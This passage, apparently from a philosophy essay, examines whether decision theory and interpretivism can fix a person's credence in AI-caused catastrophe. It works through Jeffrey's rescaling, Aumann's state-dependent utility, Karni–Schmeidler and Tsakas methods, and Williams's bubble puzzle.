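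As with Karl, a choice that affects the risk does not help the interpreter decide between the interpretations. Suppose that, on the 10 percent interpretation, Nadia thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she will donate to an AI safety campaign. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 8 percent if she donates and 12 percent if she doesn't, and after allowing for the money, donating has a utility of 0.1 and not donating −0.1. Given the same preferences, those chances become about 43 and 56 percent on the 50 percent interpretation, and about 0.4 and 0.6 percent on the half-percent interpretation. On all three, she would rather have it true that she donates. Her credence that she will donate also changes a little, from 50 percent to 46 percent on the most pessimistic interpretation.

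Karl's saving for his grandchildren favored one interpretation of him over the other. Nadia's other preferences can't count against any of these interpretations, because each value of c adjusts all her credences and utilities together.

Preferring it to be true that she donates is not quite the same as being disposed to donate. Broome illustrates the difference with two selfish twins who think alike. Each must act nicely or nastily without knowing what the other will do. They get 5 each if both are nice and 1 each if both are nasty, but if only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Learning that she was going to be nice would be good news for either twin, since the other would probably be nice too. But she gets more by being nasty, whatever the other does. Broome concludes that Jeffrey's theory works better as an account of what people value than of what they should choose.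 An interpreter who inferred Nadia's preferences directly from her choices could therefore get some of them wrong. Other decision theories handle the twins better by considering only what an act would cause, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that these theories usually build on Jeffrey's and leave credences just as undetermined.

The rescaling changes each credence by c times the product of that credence and the proposition's utility, so it has no effect on propositions that Nadia is neutral about. If she doesn't care how a coin lands, her credence in heads stays at 50 percent. The rescaling also has little effect when she is nearly certain of something, because learning what she already expects would tell her little and so has a utility close to zero. Her preferences therefore constrain her credences least on uncertain matters that she cares about a great deal, and for most people AI catastrophe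 would be one of those.

### Hopes and fears without limit

The range would be narrower if Nadia had stronger hopes and fears about other things. Suppose she also believes in heaven and hell, so her utilities run from −500 to 100, while catastrophe still has a credence of 10 percent and a utility of −5 on the original interpretation. Then c must lie between −0.01 and 0.002, which puts her credence in catastrophe between 9.9 and 10.5 percent. If her utilities had no limit in either direction, c would have to be 0, and her preferences would fix her credences exactly.

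Nadia's preferences still wouldn't fix her credence if her utilities were unlimited in only one direction. If they had no upper limit but went no lower than −5, c could be anything from 0 up to 0.2, and her credence in catastrophe anything between zero and 10 percent.

It is hard to say what a person with unbounded utilities would be like. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe them as people who, for any proposition, would prefer some other one, but Broome notes that preferences can lack a top and a bottom without being unbounded. For example, each improvement might be smaller than the last, so that the utilities approach a ceiling without reaching it. Broome finds Jeffrey's statement of what unboundedness requires of preferences opaque, so he can't tell how common people with unbounded utilities would be.

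Some philosophers consider unbounded utilities irrational because of the St. Petersburg game, which offers an endless series of larger and less likely prizes and so has an infinite expected value. Broome replies that Jeffrey's theory can allow them because it doesn't let anyone construct such a gamble at will. But an interpretivist could hardly rely on unbounded utilities. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that unbounded desires would then be a condition for having any beliefs, and it would be strange to say that someone had no opinion about the weather because there was a limit to how much she wanted things.

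### The trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that an interpretivist who relies on any existing representation theorem faces a trilemma. Some theorems leave a person's credences underdetermined. Others are inapplicable because they require preferences that nobody has. The rest are inaccessible to the interpreter because they require facts about the person's mind that nobody could learn from the physical facts alone.

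Hattiangadi and Stefánsson illustrate underdetermination with a woman called Karla and two propositions. The first is that it will snow in London in December 2020 and Karla will have a successful career. The second replaces London with Copenhagen. They think there is surely a fact about which proposition Karla considers more likely, but that Jeffrey's theory does not determine it.

The example also needs Karla to care where it snows. If she doesn't, the two propositions are equally desirable to her, so the rescaling multiplies both credences by the same factor and can't change their order. Davidson explains how to rank the probabilities of two equally desirable sentences from how the speaker ranks their negations.

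The order can change if Karla does care. Suppose she will be living in Copenhagen and loves snow. On one interpretation, her credence in the London proposition is 20 percent and its utility is 0.2, while her credence in the Copenhagen proposition is 30 percent and its utility is 0.8. With c = −0.8, the credences become about 17 and 11 percent, so the London proposition is now the likelier one. The same can happen with AI catastrophe. Suppose Nadia has no stake in how a coin lands. Her credence that it will land heads twice in a row is 25 percent on every interpretation, so she considers catastrophe less likely than two heads on an interpretation that gives it 10 percent, and more likely on one that gives it 50 percent.

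The statistician Leonard Savage obtained unique probabilities by requiring much more of the person, who must have preferences over every possible way of assigning consequences to states of the world, including ways that no real act could bring about. Some of these are constant acts, which have the same consequence whatever happens. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have since shown that two constant acts would be enough. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that even two are too many if Karla thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone. A constant act would need to have the same consequence for her whether the meteorite killed everyone or humanity lasted another 200,000 years, which is impossible, and no sensible person would think it was possible.

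The objection applies equally to extinction by AI, and it is separate from the problem that money loses its value if the event bet on happens. Savage's theory also requires the interpreter to list the states, acts and consequences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that the interpreter can't tell from the physical facts whether Karla divides up the possibilities the same way.

Richard Bradley obtained unique probabilities by adding preferences between conditionals to Jeffrey's theory. In his example, someone might rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that we couldn't reveal this preference by offering a guest a choice between meals, such as chicken with wine or beef with beer. Davidson's interpreter could perhaps show Nadia the conditional sentences themselves. But Davidson's test for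 "not both" finds only connectives for which the truth of the whole sentence depends only on the truth of its parts, and on Bradley's account "if" isn't one of them.

In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (2022), the philosopher James Joyce recommends a more direct remedy for the complaint that Jeffrey's theory yields no unique credences. Anyone who wants them, he answers, can impose separate constraints on beliefs alongside the constraints on preferences. Suppose it is simply a fact about Nadia that she is less confident in AI catastrophe than in a coin landing heads three times in a row, and more confident in it than in four heads in a row. Her credence in catastrophe must then lie between 6.25 and 12.5 percent, and comparisons with other coin tosses would narrow the range further.

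Joyce can take these comparisons as given because he doesn't try to reduce credences to preferences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that an interpretivist can't do the same, since being more confident in one thing than another is part of what interpretation was meant to explain. This objection seems decisive against deriving Nadia's credences from her preferences alone. But an interpreter might still find other physical signs of her confidence, such as which claims she double-checks before repeating them.

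### Grams, ounces and degrees

Davidson knew that preferences do not fix a single set of probabilities in Jeffrey's theory, and called this "conceptually and practically appropriate". He expected the same looseness in the interpretation of speech, where we can assign different meanings to someone's words if we make compensating changes to the beliefs we attribute to her. He thought this no more troublesome than being able to measure weight in grams or ounces, and also compared it with measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Centigrade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that it is the overall pattern of the numbers that matters, and that the pattern is the same on either scale.

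The comparison suits a different observation, which Lyle Zynda made in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000). If Nadia has a credence of 10 percent in catastrophe, multiplying each of her credences by 9 and adding 1 gives 1.9 for catastrophe and 9.1 for its absence. These numbers add up to 11, so they are not probabilities. But they account for exactly the same preferences if we adjust the rule for combining them with utilities. So a representation theorem alone can't show that Nadia's degrees of belief are probabilities. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg object more generally that such theorems show only that a person can be described in a certain way, not that the description is true.

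An interpretivist can reply that our ordinary understanding of belief and choice favors the description in which people maximize expected utility. Or they can reply that the two descriptions might state the same facts in different units, which is plausible because Zynda's numbers always order propositions from least to most likely in the same way as the original credences.

Davidson's comparison with temperature scales is much less plausible for the interpretations that Jeffrey's theory leaves open. If Monday was warmer than Tuesday in Fahrenheit, it was also warmer in Centigrade. But Nadia finds AI catastrophe less likely than two heads in a row on one permitted interpretation and more likely on another. Critics including William Child and Ian Hacking doubt that the indeterminacy in Davidson's theory is as superficial as he suggests.

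A defender of Davidson could deny that there is any fact about whether Nadia finds two heads or AI catastrophe more likely. Physicists similarly conclude from special relativity that some pairs of distant events have no absolute order in time, because observers in relative motion can disagree about which came first. Perhaps the only facts about Nadia are her preferences and whatever follows from them. This position is consistent, but it is hard to believe because she could probably tell us at once which she finds more likely.

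I think Davidson has a better reply, which is to let charity help choose the value of c.

The permitted interpretations differ only in that one number, which affects Nadia's credence in everything she cares about. On the 50 percent interpretation, she thinks AI catastrophe and every other bad thing more likely, and every good thing less likely, than she does on the 10 percent interpretation.

Suppose that a flood in her street has a utility of −2, and that when c = 0 her credence that the street will flood next year is 1 percent. That credence would be 2.6 percent on the interpretation that gives AI catastrophe 50 percent, and about 0.6 percent on the one that gives it half a percent. If she has read that the street floods once a century, 1 percent is the most reasonable of the three. If charity required her credence in a flood to be between 0.9 and 1.1 percent, c would have to be between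 −0.05 and 0.05, and her credence in AI catastrophe would be between 7.5 and 12.5 percent.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson would object that the interpreter can't use charity so early. To judge whether a credence is reasonable, the interpreter has to know Nadia's evidence and what her sentences mean. In Davidson's procedure, the meanings depend on which sentences she holds true, which in turn can vary with c. In their example, one interpretation gives a sentence a credence of 60 percent and another gives it 40 percent, so she holds it true only on the first.

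But the rescaling hardly affects sentences that Nadia is nearly certain of, and Davidson's interpreter can begin with those. When the coffee is in front of her, every permitted interpretation makes her almost certain that it is ready. The interpreter could learn her words for plainly visible things this way, including those for streets and floods, and settle the value of c afterward. The result would still depend on how precisely the principle of charity can define what is reasonable. *Measuring the Mental*, an article on the comparison with measurement, likewise concludes that indeterminacy of meaning comes largely from indeterminacy about rationality.

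This reply also requires Nadia to have every preference that Bolker's theorem assumes. She must be able to rank "AI kills everyone or my street floods" against every other combination of that kind, however finely we divide the possibilities. Wlodek Rabinowicz has pointed out that the theorem needs more propositions than any language has sentences. If Nadia has no settled preferences that connect AI catastrophe with ordinary events, the interpreter can't infer anything about her credence in catastrophe from her having a reasonable credence in floods. Most people know whether they would rather have a flood or a burglary, but few have considered how either one, combined with a small chance of human extinction, compares with anything else.

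## Mr. Smith and the operation: when the event changes what money is worth

Nadia's interpreter needed to know her preferences about very odd combinations of events. Offering someone a bet is much simpler. A man who would rather win $100 if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely, and Savage built his theory of probability on choices like this. In 1971 the mathematician Robert Aumann wrote to Savage about a case in which this inference fails. The economist Jacques Drèze published the letter in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*.

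Mr. Smith's wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, adds that Mr. Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and that his wife might want his opinion of her chances before she agrees to it. She asks a decision theorist to find out what he really thinks by offering him bets on the outcome. But $100 may be worth more or less to Mr. Smith if his wife dies than if she lives.

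Economists call this state-dependent utility, meaning that a good such as money is worth more or less to a person depending on which event happens. Insurance economists routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health. The assumption causes trouble only for an observer who wants to work out what somebody believes.

### The price of a ticket

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if some event X happens and nothing otherwise. Let p be Mr. Smith's credence in X, m the value to him of an extra dollar if X happens, and n its value if X does not happen. If he buys the ticket at a price of q dollars, he gains 1 − q dollars if X happens and loses q dollars if it doesn't. The highest price he should pay is the one at which the expected gain equals the expected loss:

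p·(1 − q)·m = (1 − p)·q·n

Solving for q gives

q = p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)·n)

If Mr. Smith's credence in X is 20 percent and a dollar is worth the same to him whether or not X happens, he should pay up to 20 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if X happens. If a dollar would be worth only a tenth as much to him when X happens, he should pay no more than about 2.4 cents, and if it would be worth nothing, he should pay nothing.

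An observer who sees only the price can't infer the credence. A price of 2.4 cents fits a credence of 2.4 percent if m equals n, 20 percent if m is a tenth of n, and about 71 percent if m is a hundredth of n.

### Four husbands

Baccelli describes four ways Mr. Smith might react to his wife's death. In each case he has a definite credence that she will die, and if she lives, his utility for money equals the number of dollars he has won.

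A cautious Mr. Smith would take fewer risks without her support. Baccelli represents this by giving x dollars a utility of √x if she dies. Suppose his credence that she will die is 50 percent. He can bet that she will die, or he can bet that she will live and a fair five-sided spinner will land on 1, which together have a probability of 10 percent. If the prize is $100, he prefers the spinner bet, which has an expected utility of 10, compared with 5 for the bet on her death. If the prize is $9, he prefers the bet on her death, which has an expected utility of 1.5, compared with 0.9 for the spinner bet. An observer would draw opposite conclusions about which event he thinks more likely, depending on the size of the prize.

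If she died, an ascetic Mr. Smith would give up all worldly concerns and would rather not have the money, so x dollars would have a utility of −x for him. His credence that she will die is one in three. But he would prefer a ticket on something impossible, which can never pay, to a ticket on her death. If we inferred his credences from his bets, we would wrongly conclude that he thinks the impossible event is more likely than her death.

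Both of these husbands break one of Savage's axioms, so an observer would at least notice that something was wrong. A downhearted Mr. Smith is harder to detect because he obeys all of the axioms. If his wife died, he would carry on but enjoy everything half as much, so m is half of n. If his credence that she will die is 50 percent, he will pay up to 33 cents for a ticket on her death. At any stakes, he bets like a man who values money equally in both cases and has a credence of one in three.

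The observer can make the same adjustment for any credence between 0 and 1. To replace p with another credence p′, the observer multiplies the utility of money if she dies by p/p′, and its utility if she lives by (1 − p)/(1 − p′). The expected utility of every bet stays the same. The observer has even more freedom here than in rescaling Nadia's attitudes, because he can adjust each event separately. In Nadia's case, a reasonable credence in floods also limited her credence in AI catastrophe.

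If his wife died, the last husband would be too devastated to care about anything he won, so m is 0 and he will pay nothing for a ticket on her death. He too obeys Savage's axioms, and Savage's theorem assigns her death a probability of zero, even if his actual credence is 50 percent. Decision theorists call an event null for a person whose choices never depend on what he would receive if it happened. Baccelli calls an event cognitively null for Mr. Smith if he is certain it won't happen, and conatively null if no prize would matter to him when it did. His choices among bets are the same in either case.

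Baccelli concludes that an observer can safely infer very little about the credences of someone who obeys all of Savage's axioms. If the prizes attached to an event affect the person's choices, the observer can infer that the person's credence in that event is above zero. The observer can't tell which of two events the person thinks more likely.

### The election expert and extinction

Baccelli also imagines someone who needs to predict an election in a remote country and consults a local expert. The expert believes a certain candidate will win, but she thinks his victory would be such a disaster for her country that she wouldn't care about any money she received afterward. She will therefore pay nothing for a ticket on his victory and up to a full dollar for a ticket on his defeat. Anyone who relied on her bets would conclude that he was certain to lose.

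The expert would at least be alive to collect her winnings, and another expert with milder political views might enjoy them. Nobody could collect on Ruth's and Martin's tickets on AI catastrophe, so m is 0 even for someone who doesn't mind extinction, and the formula gives a price of zero at any credence short of certainty. Tickets on survival don't distinguish their credences either, because both Ruth and Martin should pay up to a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if humanity survives, leaving aside the wait for the money. The exception is a bet that pays the pessimist in advance, which works more like a loan.

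Savage answered Aumann by describing the prizes more fully, as "$100 and my wife has died" or "$100 and my wife has lived". Mr. Smith can then value the two differently without breaking any axiom. Baccelli objects that Savage's theory requires preferences over every assignment of prizes to events, so Mr. Smith would have to consider a bet that gave him "$100 and my wife has lived" if she died. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) reports that Savage conceded the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

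Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, says some early theorists saw no harm in assuming that money is worth the same whether or not the event happens, because the assumption correctly predicts which bets people will choose. Tsakas replies that we often want to know a person's beliefs for reasons other than predicting their bets. An investor who consults an expert on house prices wants to know what will happen to prices, and doesn't care whether the expert is about to buy a house.

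That is a good reason to want to know Mr. Smith's credence, if he has one. But it doesn't show an interpretivist that he has one, because Tsakas assumes that an actual belief underlies the choices. If two credences make equally good sense of everything Mr. Smith does, the usefulness of a single answer doesn't make either one correct.

### Asking about outcomes with stated odds

The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed a way to separate the two factors, which Baccelli explains. The observer first uses Mr. Smith's ordinary bets to find the ratio of p·m to (1 − p)·n. Mr. Smith then answers questions about imaginary lotteries over outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$100 and the operation has failed". The lotteries have stated probabilities, so his own opinion of the operation is irrelevant, and the observer can use his answers to find the ratio of m to n.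 Dividing the first ratio by the second gives p/(1 − p), provided that Mr. Smith's attitudes to money in each event are consistent between his bets and his answers.

The method works for the downhearted husband. His bets show that p·m is half of (1 − p)·n, and the imaginary lotteries show that m is half of n, so p equals 1 − p and his credence is 50 percent. The method also works for the cautious and ascetic husbands, whose utilities differ in more complicated ways.

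For the devastated husband, p·m and m are both 0, so dividing one by the other gives no answer. But the method still shows that he is indifferent between "$100 and the operation has failed" and "$0 and the operation has failed". No prize would matter to him if she died, so his refusal to bet on her death is no sign that he thinks she will live.

The same goes for extinction. Martin would presumably be indifferent between "$100 and everyone is dead" and "$0 and everyone is dead". If so, his refusal to buy a ticket on AI catastrophe is no evidence that he thinks it impossible, but his credence could still be any number.

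### Paying to change the risk

An archer who bets that he will miss the target can miss on purpose. Economists call this moral hazard, and it usually makes beliefs harder to infer from bets. Drèze, who used this example, saw that it could also help us infer them.

Suppose a bettor can change the probability of X from 25 percent to 75 percent at no cost to himself, and does so whenever his bet makes it worthwhile. An observer who wants to assign him different credences must multiply the utility of money by some number k if X happens and by some number j if it doesn't, and divide the credences by the same numbers. The new credences have to add up to 1 in both situations:

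0.25/k + 0.75/j = 1

0.75/k + 0.25/j = 1

Many pairs of numbers satisfy either equation alone, but only k = 1 and j = 1 satisfy both. So the original credences are the only ones that fit.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, proves a general version of this result. The proof requires the bettor to have enough different ways of influencing events. It also assumes that the value of money depends only on which event happens, not on which bet he holds, and that there are no null events.

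In *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (2019), Baccelli argues that influence of this kind does not solve the problem in general.

No prize matters after extinction, so money bets can't measure someone's credence in it, even if he can influence the risk. But we can ask what he would give up to lower the risk. Suppose Martin would do up to 3 hours of unpaid work to lower the chance of AI catastrophe by one percentage point, and up to 90 hours to remove it altogether. If he minds every hour equally, removing the risk is worth 30 times as much to him as lowering it by one point, so his credence is 30 percent. We don't need to know how bad he thinks extinction would be, because that scales both amounts equally.

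The calculation works only if Martin believes that the work would lower the risk by exactly one point. A real campaign can't guarantee that reduction. If we know only that he would give 3 hours to a campaign, he might think that it would lower the risk by one point, or that it would lower it by a tenth of a point and that extinction would be ten times as bad. The interpreter therefore also has to work out his credences about how much the campaign would lower the risk.

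Karni later developed a version in which the observer can see what people do to influence events. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* builds on that version, using people's choices to identify bets that would leave them equally well off whatever happened. A large enough payment might make up for a broken leg, but no payment could make up for extinction. For Martin, such a bet would have to impose a loss that made survival just as bad as extinction.

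### Using information

A loan officer who often turns down applicants from a certain group may believe that they will default, or she may simply dislike them. Better information about the applicants should change her decisions more if the reason is belief than if it is dislike. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu 2019) shows how to recover both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how often people make each choice under two amounts of information, one strictly greater than the other. If the observer already knows how the information relates to the facts, one amount is enough.

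Tsakas points out that this takes many independent observations, which nobody can collect for a one-time event such as a presidential election. Human extinction is about as clear a case as there could be. An interpreter who knew all of Martin's dispositions could consider how he would react to many possible warnings instead of waiting for real ones. But as with Karl and the official announcement, the interpreter would also need to know how much weight Martin gave to each warning.

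Tsakas's own method uses a second event, called a proxy, that the person has no stake in once the outcome of the first is known. In his example, a woman's husband is paralyzed and may recover. He has a 50 percent chance of receiving an experimental drug rather than a placebo. She cares very much whether he recovers, but if she knew whether he had recovered, she wouldn't care which treatment he had received. So bets about the treatment, settled separately for each outcome, should reveal her beliefs about it.

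Suppose she says there is an 80 percent chance that he received the drug if he recovers, and a 40 percent chance if he doesn't. Let a be her credence that he will recover. The overall chance of the drug is 50 percent, so

0.8·a + 0.4·(1 − a) = 0.5

which makes a equal to 25 percent. This includes the possible benefit of the drug, and Tsakas wants her credence without it. Her credence that he will recover on the placebo is 0.25 × 0.2, or 5 percent, and the chance of the placebo is 50 percent. Her credence that he will recover if he received the placebo is therefore 10 percent.

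Tsakas shows how to construct a proxy without a trial like this, using a prediction of uncertain origin. Suppose Martin sees a prediction that AI will kill everyone, and knows there is a 50 percent chance that a panel of researchers made it and a 50 percent chance that a machine printed it at random. If he gave the same two answers about the panel as the wife gave about the drug, his credence in AI catastrophe, leaving the prediction aside, would be 10 percent.

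Tsakas's method pays Martin for each answer only if the corresponding outcome occurs, and he can't collect anything for his answer about catastrophe. His answer about survival, 40 percent, isn't enough to determine his credence in AI catastrophe, which would be 1 percent if his other answer were about 97 percent, 10 percent if it were 80 percent, and 30 percent if it were 64 percent. Tsakas assumes in his main analysis that no outcome is null, and notes that the method otherwise applies only to the non-null outcomes.

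He could still answer the question without payment, and we might have no reason to doubt him. But we could just as well have asked him how likely he thinks AI catastrophe is.

*Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021), an earlier proposal, is less ambitious but handles extinction better. It describes a test that shows only whether a person's bets overstate or understate a credence. Applied to Martin, the test would offer him a choice between two coin tosses. The first yields either both a cash prize for him and a donation that lowers the risk of AI catastrophe, or neither. The second yields exactly one of the two. He should choose the first, because the prize is worth more to him when humanity is more likely to survive. That choice would show that his bets understate his credence in catastrophe. Since his bets put it at zero, we would learn only that it is higher.

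### Extinction by AI or by a wheel

Many experiments measure credences by comparing an uncertain event with a chance device. Martin might choose between $100 if AI kills everyone and $100 if a wheel with known odds lands on red. He should choose the wheel however small its red section is, so this comparison fails for the same reason the tickets did.

It works much better if extinction itself is at stake. Suppose Martin compares the world as it is, including whatever risk AI poses, with a world in which AI is perfectly safe but everyone dies if the wheel lands on red. Both kinds of extinction would be equally bad for him, and both kinds of survival equally good. Let S be the utility of survival, D the utility of extinction and r the probability of red. He prefers the wheel if

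(1 − r)·S + r·D > (1 − p)·S + p·D

As long as he prefers that humanity survive, this is true exactly when r is less than p. If he would accept the wheel at any probability below 30 percent and refuse it at any probability above that, his credence in AI catastrophe is 30 percent.

This comparison could distinguish the two interpretations of Karl, which his donations couldn't. On the first, he gave extinction a 1 percent chance and would hate it, and on the second, he gave it a 30 percent chance and would hardly mind. How much he minds extinction doesn't affect his choice about the wheel, so he would switch at 1 percent on the first interpretation and at 30 percent on the second.

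An interpreter could still insist that a man who switched at 30 percent had a credence of 1 percent, but only by claiming that he considered extinction by AI 30 times as great a loss as extinction by the wheel. The principle of humanity counts heavily against that claim. Smaller differences are more believable. Martin might feel responsible for the deaths if he had chosen the wheel, and so consider them twice as great a loss. He would then switch at 15 percent even though his credence was 30 percent. Assuming that the two extinctions are equally bad is therefore not entirely safe, but it is far safer than assuming that money keeps its value after everyone is dead.

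Nobody can offer Martin this choice. If somebody credible did, Martin would learn that there was a way to make AI perfectly safe, and his credence in catastrophe might fall before he answered. Karl's interpreter had the same problem with the place in the shelter. It seems better to ask which of the two worlds Martin would prefer, without supposing he can choose between them.

### Preferences that no choice could reveal

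Baccelli argues that any complete solution to Aumann's problem requires preferences that go beyond choices, at least when the person has no influence over the event. Suppose Mr. Smith prefers "$100 and the operation has succeeded" to "$0 and the operation has failed". He could never face this as a choice, because he would have to be certain both that his wife was alive and that she was dead. Karni and Schmeidler's method depends on preferences like this one. The claim that money is worth the same to him in both cases also depends on them, since it means that, apart from how he feels about her death itself, he is indifferent between having $100 with his wife alive and having it with her dead.

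In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli qualifies this conclusion. Some people judge each bet by the worst case among several probabilities instead of maximizing expected utility, as Levi allowed in Ellsberg's urn example. Their choices can sometimes identify the whole set of probabilities, even if these people can't influence events. But Baccelli adds that such solutions make no significant progress on null events, so they are little help with extinction.

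An interpretivist who counts only Martin's actual and possible choices can assign him a very wide range of credences in AI catastrophe. His bets would fit any credence short of certainty. His willingness to work or pay to lower the risk narrows the range only if we can also say how effective he thinks his efforts would be and how much he would mind extinction. Charity may rule out some answers to those questions, but many reasonable ones remain.

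Interpretivists need not be so strict. The rule that preferences must show up in choices comes from economics, and Davidson never adopted it, since his interpreter starts from which sentences Nadia would rather have true. Lewis identified a desire by its typical causes and effects, which could include relief at good news as well as action. If Martin would be relieved to hear that a wheel with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone had replaced the risk from AI, that is some evidence that his credence in AI catastrophe is above 5 percent.

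Somebody who thinks credences are inner states will object that Martin would be relieved because he already thought the risk from AI was higher than 5 percent, so his preference can't be what makes it true that he thought so. Lewis could accept that the belief explains the relief, but he would add that a state counts as that belief partly because it typically has effects like relief. The objection is more serious for an interpretivist who hopes to derive credences from preferences alone.

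If we admit these preferences, Martin's credence is only as definite as they are. He may be sure that he would prefer the wheel at one chance in a thousand and refuse it at 60 percent. At 5 percent he might say yes one day and no the next, without having learned anything new. If he has no settled preference between 2 and 40 percent, we can't use the wheel to determine which number in that range is his credence.

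## The person whose beliefs reach only a few hundred miles

Martin's preferences about the wheel left open a range of credences, any of which a sensible person could have. Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, argues that choices and evidence alone also leave much stranger interpretations open, and don't even settle whether Karl believes in an ordinary world beyond his own region. Williams calls this the bubble puzzle, and developed it from Lewis's brief remark that an interpreter can swap worlds that are alike for Karl. A similar puzzle arises about the distant future, which matters for any AI catastrophe that comes after Karl's death.

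### Karl and the seesaw

Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, out of reach. If he hits the near end, the notes will fly up and he can catch them. He hits it, and he would do the same in any similar situation.

The obvious explanation is that Karl believes he lives in a normal world and would rather be rich in it than poor. He gives almost no credence to stranger worlds and doesn't care whether he would be rich or poor in them.

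On another interpretation, Karl believes he lives in a bubble, and that things behave as usual within a few hundred miles of him but quite differently beyond that. He would rather be rich than poor in a bubble world, but doesn't care whether he is rich or poor in a normal one. He also believes that hitting the seesaw will bring him the money, so he hits it.

An interpreter can turn the obvious explanation into the bizarre one with a simple swap. For each normal world that Karl considers possible, the interpreter finds a bubble twin, a world in which Karl has the same surroundings, experiences and choices throughout his life, but with nothing at all outside. The interpreter then swaps the two worlds' credences and utilities. If Karl was nearly certain that he lived in a normal world, he is now nearly certain that he lives in a bubble, and he wants the same things there.

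### Why no choice changes

To show that this works for everything Karl might do, Williams sorts the possible worlds into cells, much like Lewis's classes of equivalent worlds. Any evidence Karl could receive, and any act he could choose, is compatible with either every world in a cell or none of them. A normal world and its bubble twin always share a cell.

In Jeffrey's decision theory, the utility of an act A is an average over the cells c:

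v(A) = Σ p(c | A) · v(c)

Here p(c | A) is Karl's credence in cell c given that he does A, and v(c) is the average utility of the worlds in c. Swapping worlds within a cell changes neither number, so the utility of every act stays the same.

New evidence makes no difference. When Karl learns something, his credence in the cells it rules out drops to zero, and his credence in the others rises in proportion. The worlds within each remaining cell keep their relative shares of his credence, so the cell's average utility stays the same. Williams shows that the same reasoning works when evidence makes something more likely but not certain.

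Instead of exchanging worlds in pairs, the interpreter could put all of each cell's credence on the bubble world or divide it equally among the cell's worlds, and Karl's choices would still fit. Karl might even have no credences about anything that distinguishes worlds in the same cell.

The size of the bubble depends on what counts as evidence and action. The bubble is enormous if Karl's evidence includes the stars he can see, but it shrinks to Karl himself if his evidence includes only his sensations.

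### The theory of choice that Lewis preferred

The proof relies on Jeffrey's theory. Lewis preferred causal decision theory, in which the value of an act depends on what it would cause, not on whether it would be good news. That difference mattered for Broome's selfish twins. A causal theorist separates out the background facts that Karl can't influence, such as whether he lives in a bubble, works out the utility of an act given each possible background, and weights the results by Karl's credence in each.

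Suppose Karl has a credence of 2 percent that he is in a bubble, and thinks that if he is, hitting the seesaw will bring hellfire down on whatever lies outside. Before deciding, he thinks he is as likely to hit it as not. The figures below adapt an example from Williams about announcing a progressive tax. Each entry for a world gives Karl's credence in it, then its utility.

| | Original | All worlds exchanged | Only the "hits" worlds exchanged |
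|---|---|---|---|
| Normal world, Karl hits | 49%, 10 | 1%, −100 | 1%, −100 |
| Bubble world, Karl hits | 1%, −100 | 49%, 10 | 49%, 10 |
| Normal world, Karl doesn't hit | 49%, 0 | 1%, 0 | 49%, 0 |
| Bubble world, Karl doesn't hit | 1%, 0 | 49%, 0 | 1%, 0 |
| Utility of hitting, Jeffrey's theory | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Utility of hitting, causal theory | 7.8 | 7.8 | −45 |

Not hitting has a utility of 0 throughout. In the last column, Karl's credence that he is in a bubble is 50 percent, but it would be 98 percent if he learned that he was going to hit the seesaw. On Jeffrey's theory, this favors hitting, because hitting is safe and profitable in the bubble. On the causal theory it is irrelevant, since hitting doesn't put anyone in a bubble. Hitting then gives Karl an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 100, so on this theory he should leave the seesaw alone.

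Lewis thought an interpreter could swap worlds within a cell at will. Williams points out that this is false on Lewis's own theory of choice, so the original argument fails. But Williams also shows how to repair it. If the interpreter swaps the normal and bubble backgrounds as wholes, as in the middle column, every act keeps its causal utility. A causal theorist can therefore rule out some rearrangements, but not the interpretation on which Karl believes in the bubble.

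### A bubble in time

Williams defines Karl's bubble over his whole life, so it has limits in time as well as space. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson likewise describe bubble interpretations as ones on which a person gives little credence to events outside their surroundings in space and time, and is indifferent to them.

Suppose Karl is sure to be dead by 2100. In a version of the puzzle where the limit is a date rather than a distance, he has ordinary beliefs and desires about everything up to 2100, but he has no settled view about anything later and doesn't care about it. There is then no fact about how likely he thinks it is that AI will kill everyone in the 22nd century.

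Karl's interpreter could already attribute to him a higher credence in a later extinction by also attributing a smaller loss. For example, if survival has a utility of 100, a 22nd-century catastrophe could have a credence of 2 percent and a utility of 0, or a credence of 20 percent and a utility of 90, since the expected loss is 2 in both cases. On the dated interpretation, catastrophe and survival have the same utility, so any credence fits equally well.

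The dated interpretation becomes awkward if Karl does things for the distant future. Suppose he plants slow-growing oaks and campaigns for safer storage of nuclear waste. The interpretation still fits his choices, because the interpreter can say that he wants acorns in the ground and waste in thicker containers for their own sake, but each such act requires another odd desire. If Karl has never done such things, the interpretation requires no odd desires, and plenty of people seem to give the 22nd century very little thought.

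If a catastrophe happened in 2045, while Karl was still working, it would be much harder to hide from him. If there were any warning, he would see the news and might stop going to work. His evidence and acts would then differ from those in a world where he retired as planned, so the two worlds would belong to different cells. The interpreter can't move credence between them without changing what Karl expects to see and do.

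The exception is still a catastrophe without warning, where the interpreter could replace Karl's credence in the catastrophe with credence in death from a burst artery. But the interpreter's freedom is limited. If Karl's credence that he will die suddenly before retirement is 3 percent, his credence in a sudden AI catastrophe before then can't be higher, because the catastrophe would kill him too.

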